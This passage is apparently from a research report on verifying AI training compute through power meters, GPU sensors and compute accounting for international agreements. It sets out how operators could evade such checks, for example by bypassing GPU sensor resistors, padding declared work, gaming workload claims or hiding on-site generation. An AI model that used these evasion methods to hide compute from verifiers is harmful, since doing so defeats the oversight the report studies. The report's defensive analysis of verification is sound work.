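The worst case occurs at an ordinary level of utilization for training a language model, so a verifier couldn't assume that only an unusual declaration would produce the peak of the curve.

Kimpson and colleagues argue, however, that an operator secretly training a frontier model would very probably use FP16 or BF16, because training in INT8 isn't practical for a model of that quality. If the verifier assumes FP16, each hidden operation uses more energy and the GPU loses INT8's speed advantage, so β falls to 0.66. That is the better figure for a rule about training compute, though it still means undeclared work could be almost twice the declared work.

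β is an upper limit, and the researchers stress that it may overstate what real hardware allows. The formula assumes the cheapest declared work, the lowest overhead and the cheapest undeclared work, all on the same GPU during the same period. Nobody has shown that one schedule can achieve all three. The formula also assumes that the GPU reaches its published peak speeds. With the speeds the researchers actually measured, β would be 0.91 instead of 1.16. Real training makes the free time harder to use as well, because much of it consists of short waits for data.

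They therefore also looked for a lower limit by experiment. In runs matched for total energy, undeclared work equal to 0.41 of the GPU's capacity passed the power test, compared with the 0.72 that the formula gives for the same declared utilization. So the true worst case for a meter that also checks the number format is between 0.41 and 1.16.

Overstating β is safe for a verifier because it avoids underestimating hidden work. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether power monitoring is worthwhile. For that decision, the 0.41 matters at least as much because it comes from a real GPU. It is also large enough to support the researchers' conclusion. The H100s in the 100 MW example could have done 6.1×10^26 operations at peak speed in 90 days, and 0.41 of that is 2.5×10^26, about the same as the estimate for the whole training run. This comparison gives only an idea of the scale, since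 an A100 result does not carry over directly to H100s.

### Adding checks to the meter

A verifier will usually know more than the power reading. Kimpson and colleagues calculate how far β falls as they add checks and assumptions. Each row of the table also includes the conditions of the rows above it.

| Added check or assumption | Condition | β |
|---|---|---|
| Checked number format | The declared work really ran in FP16 | 1.16 |
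| Known clock and data location | The verifier has a trustworthy way to observe both | not calculated |
| Re-run of the declared work | The energy per operation on the two parties' hardware differs by about 0.05 pJ | 0.34 |
| Realistic undeclared work | Hidden operations cost at least as much as in two measured INT8 transformer blocks | 0.071 |
| Overhead of a working GPU | The GPU is never cold during the period | 0.059 |

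In a re-run, the verifier executes the declared work with the original data on its own machines and measures the energy. It then has to allow only for differences between its hardware and the operator's, rather than for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ. The assumed gap of 0.05 pJ is based on measurements on three more A100s, which were within 2% to 3% of the first. The researchers have not measured the gap between different chip models. If it were 0.2 pJ, β would be about 0.54.

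Re-running everything would take a lot of computation, but samples may be enough for some purposes. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) estimates that checking randomly chosen batches of declared inference would take between 0.001% and 0.16% of a day's computation at the scale of OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Those samples are meant to confirm the declared outputs. To measure energy, they would also have to represent the whole workload's mix of tasks and data.

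The energy measurement is of little use unless the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chips. The verifier measures the work at its own clock setting, but the operator may have used a different one, which changes the voltage and therefore the energy per operation. If the assumed factor of 1.5 is right, FP16 work that uses 2.19 pJ per operation at the highest voltage would use about 1.46 pJ at the lowest. That leaves a gap of 0.73 pJ instead of 0.05, so β stays at about 1 and re-running the work adds hardly anything to the format check.

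A verifier also couldn't treat an unusual clock speed as a sign of cheating, because operators have good reasons to change it. *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) reports that adjusting clocks for individual steps of the computation can significantly cut the energy used to train language models, with almost no loss of speed. In *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), H100s and H200s generally did more work per watt under stricter power limits. The slowest setting isn't always the most efficient, since *Pagoda* (2025), a study of small AI chips for use outside data centers, found the lowest energy per operation at a medium clock speed.

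Chips report their own clock speed. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues use that reading at NVIDIA to monitor the efficiency of large numbers of GPUs (*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, 2026). But a verifier would need proof that the reading is genuine. Alternatively, the operator could agree to lock the clock speed, or the verifier could measure it with an antenna near the machines, since a circuit emits radiation at its clock frequency. The clock speed would also reveal the voltage, because each chip has a table matching the two. Kimpson and colleagues say nobody can yet deploy any of these methods for verification. They left that row of their table without a number for this reason and because they had no measurements at different clock speeds.

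The drop from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from assuming that the hidden operations do useful work. The operations that used the least energy in the experiments multiplied zeros, which produces nothing of value. For a more realistic figure, the researchers converted a layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, to INT8 and ran it on real text. The extra energy was 2.54 pJ per operation for one version of the layer and 3.21 pJ for another. Replacing 0.51 pJ with the lower confidence limit of 2.53 pJ means the same spare energy can power only a fifth as many hidden operations.

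This step is weaker than its effect on β suggests. Power readings can't establish that the undeclared work resembles those two layers, and the researchers present 0.071 as a case study, not as a lower bound for all useful computation. The layers also ran mainly in INT8, but the researchers expect hidden frontier training to use 16-bit formats. They didn't measure the same layers in FP16, so they don't combine the two assumptions. After a successful re-run, assuming FP16 for the hidden work gives a β of 0.23.

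The final reduction, to 0.059, comes from leaving out the overhead readings from a cold GPU, since a GPU that has been working throughout the period can't be cold. This narrows the overhead band from 41.2 W to 31.3 W. Uncertainty about overhead still accounts for about 70% of β. If a trusted sensor at the site measured the overhead directly, β would be about 0.030.

A verifier that could observe the clock could in principle reach 0.34 by collecting more evidence. Most of the further reduction depends on what a dishonest operator would choose to run, so 0.34, or 0.23 for hidden FP16 work, is a more realistic target for an inspection. Even 0.059 would be a lot of computation at a large site. In the 100 MW example, it would be about 3.6×10^25 operations, below California's threshold but more than three times the EU's.

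### Limits of the A100 result

All the measurements come from one GPU model, running one driver version, on one cluster. The formula applies to other chips, but every number in it would need remeasuring. Newer chips could also weaken the argument that hidden training has to use a slower 16-bit format. The H100 supports FP8, in which a developer can train at roughly twice the BF16 peak speed, so γ could be 2 for hidden training as well as for hidden inference.

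β is probably too low because the clock measurements are missing. An operator that can choose its clock speed has a wider range of energy per operation for its declared work, and may also be able to run the hidden work using less energy per operation.

The energy figures come from a counter inside the GPU, and NVIDIA publishes no accuracy specification for that counter on the A100. The researchers took their 5% margin from NVIDIA's documentation for much older GPUs. A verifier would use a separate meter with its own errors, and a meter further from the chip would also record cooling and power-conversion losses. These errors and losses would both widen the overhead band and raise β.

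No version of the formula covers a whole facility. Each GPU has its own utilization and free time, and the operator decides how to divide the declared work among thousands of them. The operator could keep some GPUs fully busy and leave others half idle, and β for the site would depend on that choice. Kimpson and colleagues leave this question open.

A more detailed power reading might lower β. The formula uses only the total energy over a period because it lets the energy per operation and the overhead change freely from moment to moment. But a real chip's power can change only so fast, and its clock follows rules built into the hardware, so a second-by-second record might rule out some schedules that the total allows. The researchers also recommend reading power together with other signals. This fits with Baker's earlier support for compute accounting, which compares what a site could have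 computed with what its declared work accounts for.

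## The view that electricity belongs in a wider account of compute

Compute accounting works like a financial audit. The verifier measures how much computation a site's chips could have done, checks the work the operator declares, and examines the remainder. If the remainder is too small for a prohibited training run, no such run could have happened on those chips. Electricity readings help with the measurement, but the conclusion does not depend on them alone.

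Baker and four co-authors give formulas for this in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart describe the same approach in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Both reports are about agreements between rival states, so they assume a dishonest operator may be backed by a government's resources.

Accounts of compute use chip-hours or operations rather than kilowatt-hours. Baker and colleagues compare the resources that AI development uses and find chips the easiest to account for, because they are bulky and have few other large-scale uses. Electricity is also hard to hide in the quantities AI development needs, but it has many other uses, and tracing a power plant's output to every customer would be difficult.

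### Checking the declared work

An operator could invent work to explain what its chips were doing, so the verifier must first check that the declared work happened, mainly by re-running random samples of it. During training, developers regularly save checkpoints, which are snapshots of the model's parameters. The verifier picks two consecutive checkpoints, trains the model from the earlier one, and checks whether the result approximately matches the later one. Both sides need to trust the computers that do this, because the code and the model are valuable secrets.

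A matching result doesn't prove that the operator did the training. For example, the declared code might overwrite the parameters with values hidden in the training data. Baker and colleagues suggest further tests, such as requiring a random order for the training data and checking that the model has memorized the data it was most recently trained on. They say it is unclear which combination of tests would rule out every forgery.

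An operator could also hide secret work by exaggerating how much computation its real work took. It could declare the same job twice, or pad the code with calculations that its chips never performed. A search for near-duplicates would catch the repeated job, but Baker and colleagues consider padding harder to detect.

A verifier can account for some chip time without re-running the work. Cryptocurrency mining, for example, produces results that anyone can check quickly. Scher and Thiergart also propose dividing a site into groups of, say, 128 chips with only slow connections between groups. Chips that generate text for users can work in small groups, but training a large model across many chips requires exchanging large amounts of data between them. The verifier could then rule out that these chips were part of a large training run, however efficiently they worked. Better methods for training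 over slow connections would weaken this argument.

### Counting active chip-hours

Undeclared work takes chip time, so it makes the declared work look slower than it should be. The simplest of Baker and colleagues' three formulas compares the hours the chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours explained = declared model FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × MFU)

This account uses electricity only to show when the chips were working. Baker and colleagues suggest putting a meter on the equipment that distributes power to each server. Working and idle periods should be easy to tell apart at that level, since the Brookhaven server's maximum draw was more than four times its idle draw.

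The formula assumes that the operator ran its declared work efficiently. The verifier chooses a high MFU because a low one would credit the operator with more hours than the work needed, and the operator could use the extra hours in secret.

Suppose a site has 15,000 H100s, which could run for 32.4 million GPU-hours in 90 days. The meters show 30 million active GPU-hours, and the operator declares a training run of 4×10^25 FLOPs, about the size of Llama 3.1 405B. At its BF16 peak, an H100 can do 3.56×10^18 operations an hour. At an assumed MFU of 50%, it does 1.78×10^18, so the declared run accounts for about 22.5 million GPU-hours. The other 7.5 million, or 25% of the active GPU-hours, are unexplained.

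That remainder could have an innocent explanation. An operator that achieved an MFU of about 37% would have needed all 30 million hours for the declared run. But in the same 30 million hours, an operator that achieved 50% could have completed the declared run and used the spare 7.5 million hours for another 1.3×10^25 FLOPs.

The result depends heavily on the assumed MFU.

| Assumed MFU | Hours explained | Hours unexplained | Unexplained share |
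|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 28.1 million | 1.9 million | 6% |
| 50% | 22.5 million | 7.5 million | 25% |
| 60% | 18.7 million | 11.3 million | 38% |

Lowering the assumed MFU to 40% nearly removes the false alarm, but it also helps a dishonest operator. If the true MFU was 50%, the declared run took 22.5 million hours, but the verifier allows 28.1 million. The difference is enough for 10^25 undeclared FLOPs, which is the EU threshold.

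A 25% remainder could hide 1.3×10^25 FLOPs, which is more than the EU threshold of 10^25 but only about an eighth of California's 10^26. This account would therefore rule out a secret run at the site large enough to reach California's threshold, but not one large enough to reach the EU's. An operator who managed to split one run across eight similar sites could still reach 10^26 FLOPs, so a verifier also has to add up the remainders from different sites.

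### Estimating operations from power

Undeclared work also uses energy. Baker and colleagues' second formula starts from an estimate of every operation the chips executed, which the verifier gets by multiplying power by energy efficiency and adding up the results over time:

hardware operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

The verifier compares this total with the operations that the declared work can explain:

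hardware operations explained = declared model FLOPs × (HFU ÷ MFU)

The ratio of HFU to MFU is 1 if the chips repeat no calculations and higher if they recompute intermediate results. With this method, the verifier has to know the energy efficiency and put a limit on the ratio, but doesn't have to guess how efficiently the operator used its chips' time.

Scher and Thiergart illustrate the problem with an operator that declares a run of 10^25 FLOPs when its chips executed 1.5×10^25 because of recomputation. Even with a perfect power estimate, a verifier that assumed a ratio of executed to declared operations of 1 would find 0.5×10^25 operations unexplained. Allowing for one complete repeat of the forward pass would raise the ratio to about 1.33 and still leave about 0.17×10^25 unexplained.

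Accepting a ratio of 1.5 would clear the honest operator, but another operator could declare the same ratio, recompute nothing, and use the allowance for secret work. In the example with 4×10^25 declared FLOPs, that allowance would be 2×10^25 FLOPs, twice the EU threshold. Re-running the declared code would show how much it recomputes, but the operator may have used a different version on its own chips.

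Because energy efficiency varies with the kind of work, Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier might be able to infer only a set of possible workloads, such as one number of operations if a chip was training and another if it was generating text. The operator would then have to produce the results of one of those workloads.

They show how an operator could exploit such a menu. Suppose one server's meter reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator runs B on the first server and A on the second, completing 200 operations of each job, but claims to have run A on the first and B on the second. Each claim fits its meter reading, but together they account for only 100 operations of each job, so half the work is undeclared. The remedy is to reject a set of claims if another assignment of the same jobs to the servers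 would have completed more of both.

This method relies on electricity more than the other two, and it has the weakest experimental support. Baker and colleagues thought small errors might be possible for any given workload, but the A100 results of Kimpson and colleagues later showed how large the errors can be when an operator is hiding work.

### Matching power signatures

Baker and colleagues' third method uses the pattern of power draw over time. The verifier works out what pattern each declared job should produce and counts the hours that match:

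chip-hours explained = chip-hours with the expected signature of a verified job

The signature can include other measurements, such as the flow of data in and out of the chips. The verifier could find the signature by running the declared job on similar hardware, or the operator could calculate it from a model of the job.

An honest but inefficient operator should do better under this method than under the chip-hour count, because slow code has its own signature, which the verifier can compare with the readings. But the method assumes that no other way of running the job has the same signature. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might compress a job into fewer chip-hours while preserving its signature, and then use the time it saved. Nobody has established how practical this would be, though Kimpson has recorded GPU activity in which training was hidden among declared work for users.

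Scher and Thiergart suggest recording signatures at the monitored site itself. An inspector would read the code while the operator ran its usual permitted jobs, and record the power draw and network activity. If later readings matched, the inspector would not need to see the code again. The operator would have to let the inspector back in after major software changes, and it is unclear how stable the signatures would be between those changes.

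A verifier can combine signatures with the chip-hour count. If an operator changed its software to exceed the assumed MFU, the change might show up as an unfamiliar signature. Combining the chip-hour count with the power estimate is harder for training, because their strictest versions make conflicting assumptions. The chip-hour count assumes the best achievable MFU, which may require recomputation, while the power estimate assumes no recomputation.

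### Remedies for false alarms

The chip-hour count and the power estimate are both strict by design, so they will sometimes flag honest operators. For the chip-hour count, Baker and colleagues recommend assuming the best MFU achievable in practice for the particular model and cluster, rather than a large overestimate. A verifier could base this figure on results from similar clusters or on a detailed model of the hardware. In the example, evidence that nobody could have exceeded 40% MFU on that cluster would reduce the unexplained hours from 7.5 million to 1.9 million.

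The verifier could also help the operator reach the assumed efficiency. Between rivals, this would mean sharing technology, which may be politically awkward. But Baker and colleagues argue that the verifier would give away little, since developers commonly reach an MFU of around 50% already and MFU can't exceed 100%.

For the power estimate, the agreement could cap operators' ratio of HFU to MFU. The strictest cap, 1, would ban recomputation and make training substantially less efficient. Text generation normally involves no recomputation, so the method suits it better than training.

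Some remainders will still be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier first ask for an explanation, then investigate the site more closely, for instance by re-running a larger sample of its work. If doubts remained, the verifier could ask for more intrusive access, such as letting people inspect the declared code directly. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of partial penalties to deter an operator from accumulating many small discrepancies into a serious violation.

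### Feasibility

Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of compute accounting as "medium" and estimate that it would take less than a year to design and implement. "Medium" means that the method needs some technical innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. For the time estimate, they assume political will comparable to the American response to the September 11 attacks, and they have low confidence in most of their ratings. They think limits on the connections between chips could also be ready within a year, but they expect partial re-running to take one to five years, so an account that relied on re-running would presumably have to wait.

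Baker and colleagues think that counting chip-hours and declared operations needs little new research, but that predicting the best MFU and the power signature of a given job is still an open problem. They expect determined states to be able to evade methods based on external sensors until research has advanced substantially. Even then, they think such methods will suit rules that can tolerate a small share of undeclared compute. A small share is more likely to be tolerable early in an agreement, because the same share becomes more dangerous as the number of chips grows and training methods improve.

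### What electricity adds once other checks are in place

A verifier can use meters to determine how long the chips were active without relying on the operator's logs. In the example, a verifier without meters would have to start from all 32.4 million hours that the chips could have run, which would leave 9.9 million unexplained instead of 7.5 million. Limiting the unexplained hours also makes forgery harder, because inventing a convincing record of a training run may itself take a lot of computation, and the operator would need chip time for it.

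A meter can't show what the chips did with the remaining 7.5 million hours. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, tamper-detecting power meters could prove remotely that their readings were genuine, but they could not verify the computation itself. The total energy wouldn't settle the matter either, because the 1.3×10^25 FLOPs that might be hidden in the example are about 13% of what the chips could have done at peak speed, well within the margin that Kimpson and colleagues' A100 results leave open even after a re-run.

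Compute accounting also covers only the sites a verifier knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten see power monitoring as a complement to satellite and aerial images for finding other sites, because a data center that looks like an ordinary building may draw an unusual amount of electricity. An operator could hide this demand from the grid by generating its own power, but a power plant beside the building might then be visible from above.

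## What electricity meters record, from the utility to the chip

Every method so far starts from a power or energy reading, and what the reading covers depends on the meter's location in the data center. Grid electricity usually arrives at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage. On-site gas turbines or batteries may add to this supply. Some of the power goes to the cooling system, and the rest to uninterruptible power supplies (UPSs), whose batteries keep the servers running for a few minutes if the grid fails. Power distribution units (PDUs) divide the UPS output among racks, the cabinets that hold the servers. Each server has a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that monitors its power and temperature, and each GPU board has its own power sensor.

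| Metering point | What it includes | Accuracy | Time between readings | Who controls it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | All grid electricity entering the site | Usually within 0.2% or 0.5% | Usually 15 to 60 minutes; bills are monthly | Utility | Utility and operator |
| Substation meter | Grid electricity for the site or one building | Similar, plus a small transformer error | Set by the owner | Utility or operator | Owner of the substation |
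| Generator and battery meters | Output of turbines and generators; flow in and out of batteries | Depends on the product | Set by the owner | Operator or its power contractor | Same |
| UPS | Most of the IT load, without most of the cooling | Depends on the product | Set by the operator | Operator | Operator |
| PDU | A group of racks | Depends on the product | Set by the operator | Operator or landlord | Same, and sometimes tenants |
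| Rack meter | Servers and network switches in one rack | Depends on the product | Set by the operator | Operator or landlord | Same, and sometimes tenants |
| Server controller | One server, including processors and fans | Depends on the product | Often 5 minutes | Operator | Server administrators |
| GPU board sensor | One GPU and its memory | About 5% | About 0.1 seconds | Operator, through the chip maker's software | Anyone with an account on the server |

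The utility's meters follow accuracy standards such as ANSI C12.20 in the United States and IEC 62053-22 internationally. A class 0.5 meter must stay within 0.5% of the true value under the standard's reference conditions. In the 100 MW example, that error would change the estimate of 2.4×10^26 FLOPs by only about 0.01×10^26, whereas a plausible change in utilization moved it by a quarter, so a more accurate site meter would hardly narrow the range.

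The difference in coverage matters much more. Of the 100 MW at the example site's facility meter, about 83 MW reaches the IT equipment. The site's roughly 79,000 H100s are rated at 700 W each, so their board sensors could show at most about 56 MW in total. All three figures could be correct, but using the GPU total in a formula meant for facility energy would underestimate the compute by almost half.

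Power readings in published datasets may not cover every GPU in a job. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) measures the power of NVIDIA's B200 and B300, two GPUs from the Blackwell generation that followed the H100, but it records only one GPU's power even when a job uses several. One column in the raw data divides the output of all the GPUs by that single GPU's power, so it overstates efficiency about eightfold for an eight-GPU job. The paper calculates efficiency separately instead of using this column.

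### Site meters and chip sensors

A verifier can monitor a whole site with one meter, or a few if the site has several grid connections. The utility usually has a meter there already and has a financial reason to keep the readings accurate. But the total includes power for cooling, lighting, storage and every customer's work. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) notes that a room of GPU servers often also holds racks of ordinary processors, and that landlords who rent space to several companies often have limited knowledge of the power each rack or server uses.

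A GPU sensor avoids this mixing because it covers a single chip, but it depends on the operator's hardware and software, as the chip's activity counters do. An operator could alter or replay the readings, or tamper with the sensor itself. On most NVIDIA GPUs since 2012, the current passes through a small resistor of known value, and a monitoring chip measures the voltage across it to work out the current. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) describes how overclocking enthusiasts bypass this resistor so that the card draws more power than its limit allows. The same change would make an operator's GPU appear to use less electricity than it does.

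If a verifier attached its own sensors to the servers instead, both sides would have to vet the devices, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The servers would also need tamper-proof enclosures to stop the operator from moving chips or cables out of a sensor's reach. The example site would need almost 10,000 sensors, one for each eight-GPU server. Suitable sensors may already exist, but that paper lists both the sensors and the enclosures as unfinished engineering work.

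### How accurate GPU sensors are

NVIDIA's ±5% figure, which Kimpson and colleagues relied on, covers much older GPUs. For newer ones, the documentation for nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's monitoring tool, claimed ±5 W when Yang and colleagues tested the tool's readings. They examined more than 70 GPUs across 12 generations and put an external meter between the power supply and the card on those they could physically access. The error was within 5% in most cases, but it grew with power draw instead of staying within a fixed 5 W. On an H100 running at 700 W, a 5% error is 35 W.

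The errors differed between cards of the same model, probably because the resistors are not all identical, but each card was very consistent. On the RTX 3090, a gaming GPU, the sensor's readings rose almost perfectly in proportion to the external meter's. A verifier could correct a card's error by measuring that card once against a good meter. Across thousands of cards, random errors should partly cancel, but Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed. A bad batch of resistors, for example, could push many readings in the same direction.

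The sensors also miss much of the running time. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that regularly switches a GPU between high and low power, and used it to work out which moments contributed to each reading. The A100's sensor produces a new value every 100 milliseconds but averages power over only 25 of them, so 75% of the running time has no effect on the readings. The H100's "instant" reading has the same gap, while its default reading is an average over the past second. The V100's sensor covers 10 of every 20 milliseconds, so the V100 estimator described earlier relied on sensors that sampled half of the running time.

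These gaps cause large errors in short tests. When Yang and colleagues ran the same program four times on an A100, for 325 milliseconds in total, the reported power ranged from 80 W to 200 W. With a load that repeated every 100 milliseconds, the energy errors had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Adding short delays, so that different parts of the work fell within the sampled period, reduced the standard deviation to below 5%.

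Over a training run that lasts months, the sensor should sample many different parts of the work, so most of this error would average out unless the work repeated in time with the sampling. Yang and colleagues found no way for a user to choose when sampling begins, which should make it harder for an operator to hide work in the gaps between samples.

NVIDIA GPUs update their sensor readings only about ten times a second, so reading the sensor more often doesn't help. *PowerSensor3* (2025) describes how some researchers therefore lengthen their test programs by several orders of magnitude to collect enough samples. The paper presents an open-source external sensor, also called PowerSensor3, built to avoid these limits.

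Many NVIDIA GPUs also keep a running total of energy, which suits compute estimates better than a series of power readings. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025), the counter is available from the V100's generation onward and records the energy used since the driver was last reloaded. An operator could restart the count by reloading the driver, so a verifier would need to check for resets. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-center GPUs, including Blackwell server cards, have the counter, but many workstation and consumer cards do not. On the Blackwell cards, nvidia-smi wrongly showed the counter as missing, and the researchers found it only by querying NVIDIA's software library, NVML, directly.

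#### Later tests on the H100 and other chips

The choice of software also affected the results in a later test on H100s. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a calibrated laboratory meter to the power supplies of a server with four H100s. They trained image-recognition models and compared the energy figures for each epoch (one pass through the training data). NVML readings had a correlation of 0.99 with the laboratory meter, while nvidia-smi readings had a correlation of only 0.64, even though nvidia-smi gets its data from NVML. In 39% of epochs, nvidia-smi returned ten or fewer samples, although the researchers expected ten every second.

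Over complete training runs, both methods had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter. A high correlation doesn't rule out a consistent error, though, and nvidia-smi reported less energy than the meter. The median gap was 8.3 watt-hours for a typical one-GPU run of 67 watt-hours (about 12%). With four GPUs, the gap was about 9%.

The GPU sensor may not account for all of that gap. The laboratory meter measured the whole server, so Kocher and colleagues had to subtract the power drawn by the processors, the memory and a base load that no internal sensor covers. They used 811 W for the base load, but it ranged from 783 W when the server was idle to 941 W during a demanding processor test. That 158 W range is about half the highest average power a single H100 drew over an epoch. Because that highest average was only 305 W, the tests also provide little evidence of accuracy near the 700 W of a large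 training run.

Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, found a similarly close relationship between internal and external readings on two other NVIDIA GPUs, the L40 and the Quadro RTX 5000, with a constant offset for the power drawn by the rest of the machine. No such test seems to have been published for Blackwell chips, so ±5% is a reasonable assumption for them but not an established figure.

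AMD's sensors differ from NVIDIA's in speed and coverage. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) reports that the energy total on AMD's MI250X and MI300A updates every millisecond, about 100 times as often as NVIDIA's power readings. But the MI300A combines a processor, a GPU and memory in one package and gives a single figure for all three, so a verifier can't compare it directly with an NVIDIA board reading, which covers different equipment.

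### Electricity that the utility meter misses

Electricity that an operator generates on site doesn't pass through the utility's meter, so it doesn't appear on the bill. The best-known case is xAI's Colossus, a large AI data center in Memphis, Tennessee. *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, an article by the American advocacy group ARI, says the site draws 150 MW from the grid. Before the site was fully connected, xAI made up the shortfall in grid power with 20 gas turbines that had no permits. Outsiders learned the scale of this on-site generation from flyovers that civil society groups had paid for.

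If turbines supplied a quarter of the 100 MW example site's power, the utility meter would show an average of 75 MW, and the estimate would fall from 2.4×10^26 to 1.8×10^26 FLOPs. If they supplied about 60%, the estimate would drop below California's threshold, even though the chips had done the same work. This error always makes the estimate too low, so it matters most to a verifier who wants to show that a site could not have done a large run.

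The operator or its contractor normally controls the meters on the turbines. A verifier could ask the gas supplier for its records instead, but would then have to estimate how much electricity the fuel produced. Gas turbines typically turn between 30% and 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity, depending on the model and how hard it is running. Gas containing 100 GWh of energy could therefore produce anywhere from 30 to 40 GWh of electricity, a much wider range than the uncertainty in an electricity meter's reading. Outsiders may at least be able to tell that turbines are running, since ARI also cites a satellite analysis that found a 79% rise in peak pollution near Colossus.

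Backup power can briefly cause the same problem. In 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in Virginia led data centers to disconnect from the grid, and demand fell by 1.5 GW within 82 seconds. Vercellino and colleagues cite this event as an example of automatic switches moving expensive equipment off the grid to protect it. After such a switch, servers can keep running on batteries and generators while the utility's meter records almost no power.

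Batteries matter less for an energy total because they mostly change when the site takes electricity from the grid. A battery that could run the example site for an hour would hold 100 MWh, less than 0.05% of the 216 GWh the site uses in 90 days. Charging and discharging it every day would add some losses. The battery could also smooth out the site's demand, which is a bigger problem for a verifier trying to recognize training from how the site's power use changes over time.

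### Reporting duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report their energy use every year, except at sites that serve only defense or civil protection. A 2024 regulation specifies what they must report, including total energy and the energy used by IT equipment. Under the assumptions of the 100 MW example, a site at the 500 kW threshold would need about 20 months to reach 10^25 FLOPs, so any single site that could train such a model faster would be above the threshold. But the public database gives only combined figures for countries and the EU as a whole, so outsiders can't use it to check one company's training run.

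ARI says that neither federal nor state law in the United States sets a standard reporting requirement for data centers, and that utilities can track a site's total load but cannot tell how much of it goes to computing rather than cooling. The federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) has begun developing a survey. In March, EIA (2026) launched three voluntary pilots in Texas, Washington State, and the area around Northern Virginia and Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and planned to ask each about at least one data center, so a company with many sites could leave most of them out.

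A mandatory survey is supposed to follow the pilots. Under the agency's plan, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the pilots would end by 30 September 2026. In the EIA letter, the agency's administrator also told senators that a second group of pilots would cover at least three more states, so a national survey may still be some way off. The agency has reason to be cautious, since journalist Laila Kearney reports that it tried to survey cryptocurrency miners under emergency powers in 2024 and stopped after two companies sued, calling the survey rushed and invasive.

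The pilots include questions about annual electricity use and on-site generation. The answers could show how much electricity is missing from utility bills, but an annual total helps little in estimating a single training run. A site that averages 100 MW uses 876 GWh in a year, and a 90-day run accounts for about a quarter of that. The annual figure alone doesn't show whether the site trained one model for a year, trained four for three months each, or spent the whole time serving users.

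Voluntary standards may eventually provide more relevant figures. The G7 French Presidency's *Overview of voluntary industry-led, academic, or multistakeholder initiatives* (2026) includes IEEE P7100, a standard for measuring the environmental effects of AI. Its proposed indicators include FLOPs per job and FLOPs per kilowatt-hour. If an operator published the second figure for its training work, an analyst could multiply it by the energy used to estimate training compute without assuming chip power or utilization, but would still be relying on a figure from the operator.

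### Which meter suits which question

A verifier checking whether a site used enough electricity for a training run of a given size needs the utility meter reading and a separate reading for every on-site generator. The utility meter's error is too small to affect the result, but omitting a turbine's output could reverse it.

Meters at the UPS output or on the PDUs give a better measure of the electricity that reaches the IT equipment. With those readings, a verifier could measure the cooling overhead instead of relying on the operator's PUE, though the PUE also depends on where the meters are. PDU and rack meters can also separate the electricity use of different halls, or of tenants that don't share racks.

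Counting active chip-hours requires a meter on each server. For a run that lasts months, a reading every five minutes would probably be enough, and many server controllers can provide that. Telling training apart from other work may require much faster readings. A verifier that doesn't trust the operator would need its own sensors.

GPU sensors are most useful for calibration with a cooperative operator. The verifier could also compare the sensors' total reading with an independent meter on the same server. If someone bypassed a sensor's resistor, the server would draw more power than its components appeared to use. In Kocher and colleagues' server, the base load varied by 158 W, so this check would catch a large alteration but could miss a small one.

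## How reliable reported power usage effectiveness is

Operators normally report their own PUE, and two honest operators with identical sites can report different values if they measure IT energy at different points in the power system or over different months.

### Where the operator meters IT energy

The Green Grid, an industry group, introduced PUE in 2007. The international standard for measuring it is ISO/IEC 30134-2. ISO/IEC (2026) published the second edition in January. The standard defines three categories of PUE, from basic to advanced. *ISO/IEC 30134-2:2018*, a summary of an earlier version by the software vendor RiT Tech, lists the metering point for each category. The table applies the categories to a site that draws 100 MW, with invented but plausible losses between the UPS and the servers.

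| Category | Where the operator meters IT energy | IT power | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUE1 | UPS output | 86.0 MW | 1.16 |
| PUE2 | PDU output | 85.0 MW | 1.18 |
| PUE3 | Input of the IT equipment | 83.3 MW | 1.20 |

All three PUE values describe the same site at the same moment. An analyst converting energy to FLOPs needs PUE3, because the next step divides by the power that servers draw at their inputs. With PUE1, the analyst would count losses in the cables and PDUs as server energy and overestimate the compute by about 3%.

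An older Green Grid scheme also had a category 0, in which, according to Trellis, operators record only the peak load at the UPS output over 12 months. Peak load is a weak indicator of energy use, so a category 0 PUE is a poor basis for an estimate.

The 2026 edition changed several rules. Operators must now measure on-site generation in kilowatt-hours and follow a new requirement for energy that they cannot meter as specified. A site's PUE could therefore change between 2025 and 2026 even if nothing at the site changes.

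### Weather and empty halls

PUE is normally an annual average, but a training run may last only three months. *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), written by outside consultants for the European Commission, notes that PUE varies by season. Cool air can do much of the cooling in winter, while chillers use more electricity in summer. Suppose a site averages 1.20 over the year, 1.12 in winter and 1.28 in summer. Using the annual figure would make the estimate about 7% too low for a winter run and 7% too high for a summer one. The standard includes an "interim PUE" for periods shorter than a year, which would be more suitable if the operator calculated it for the dates of the run.

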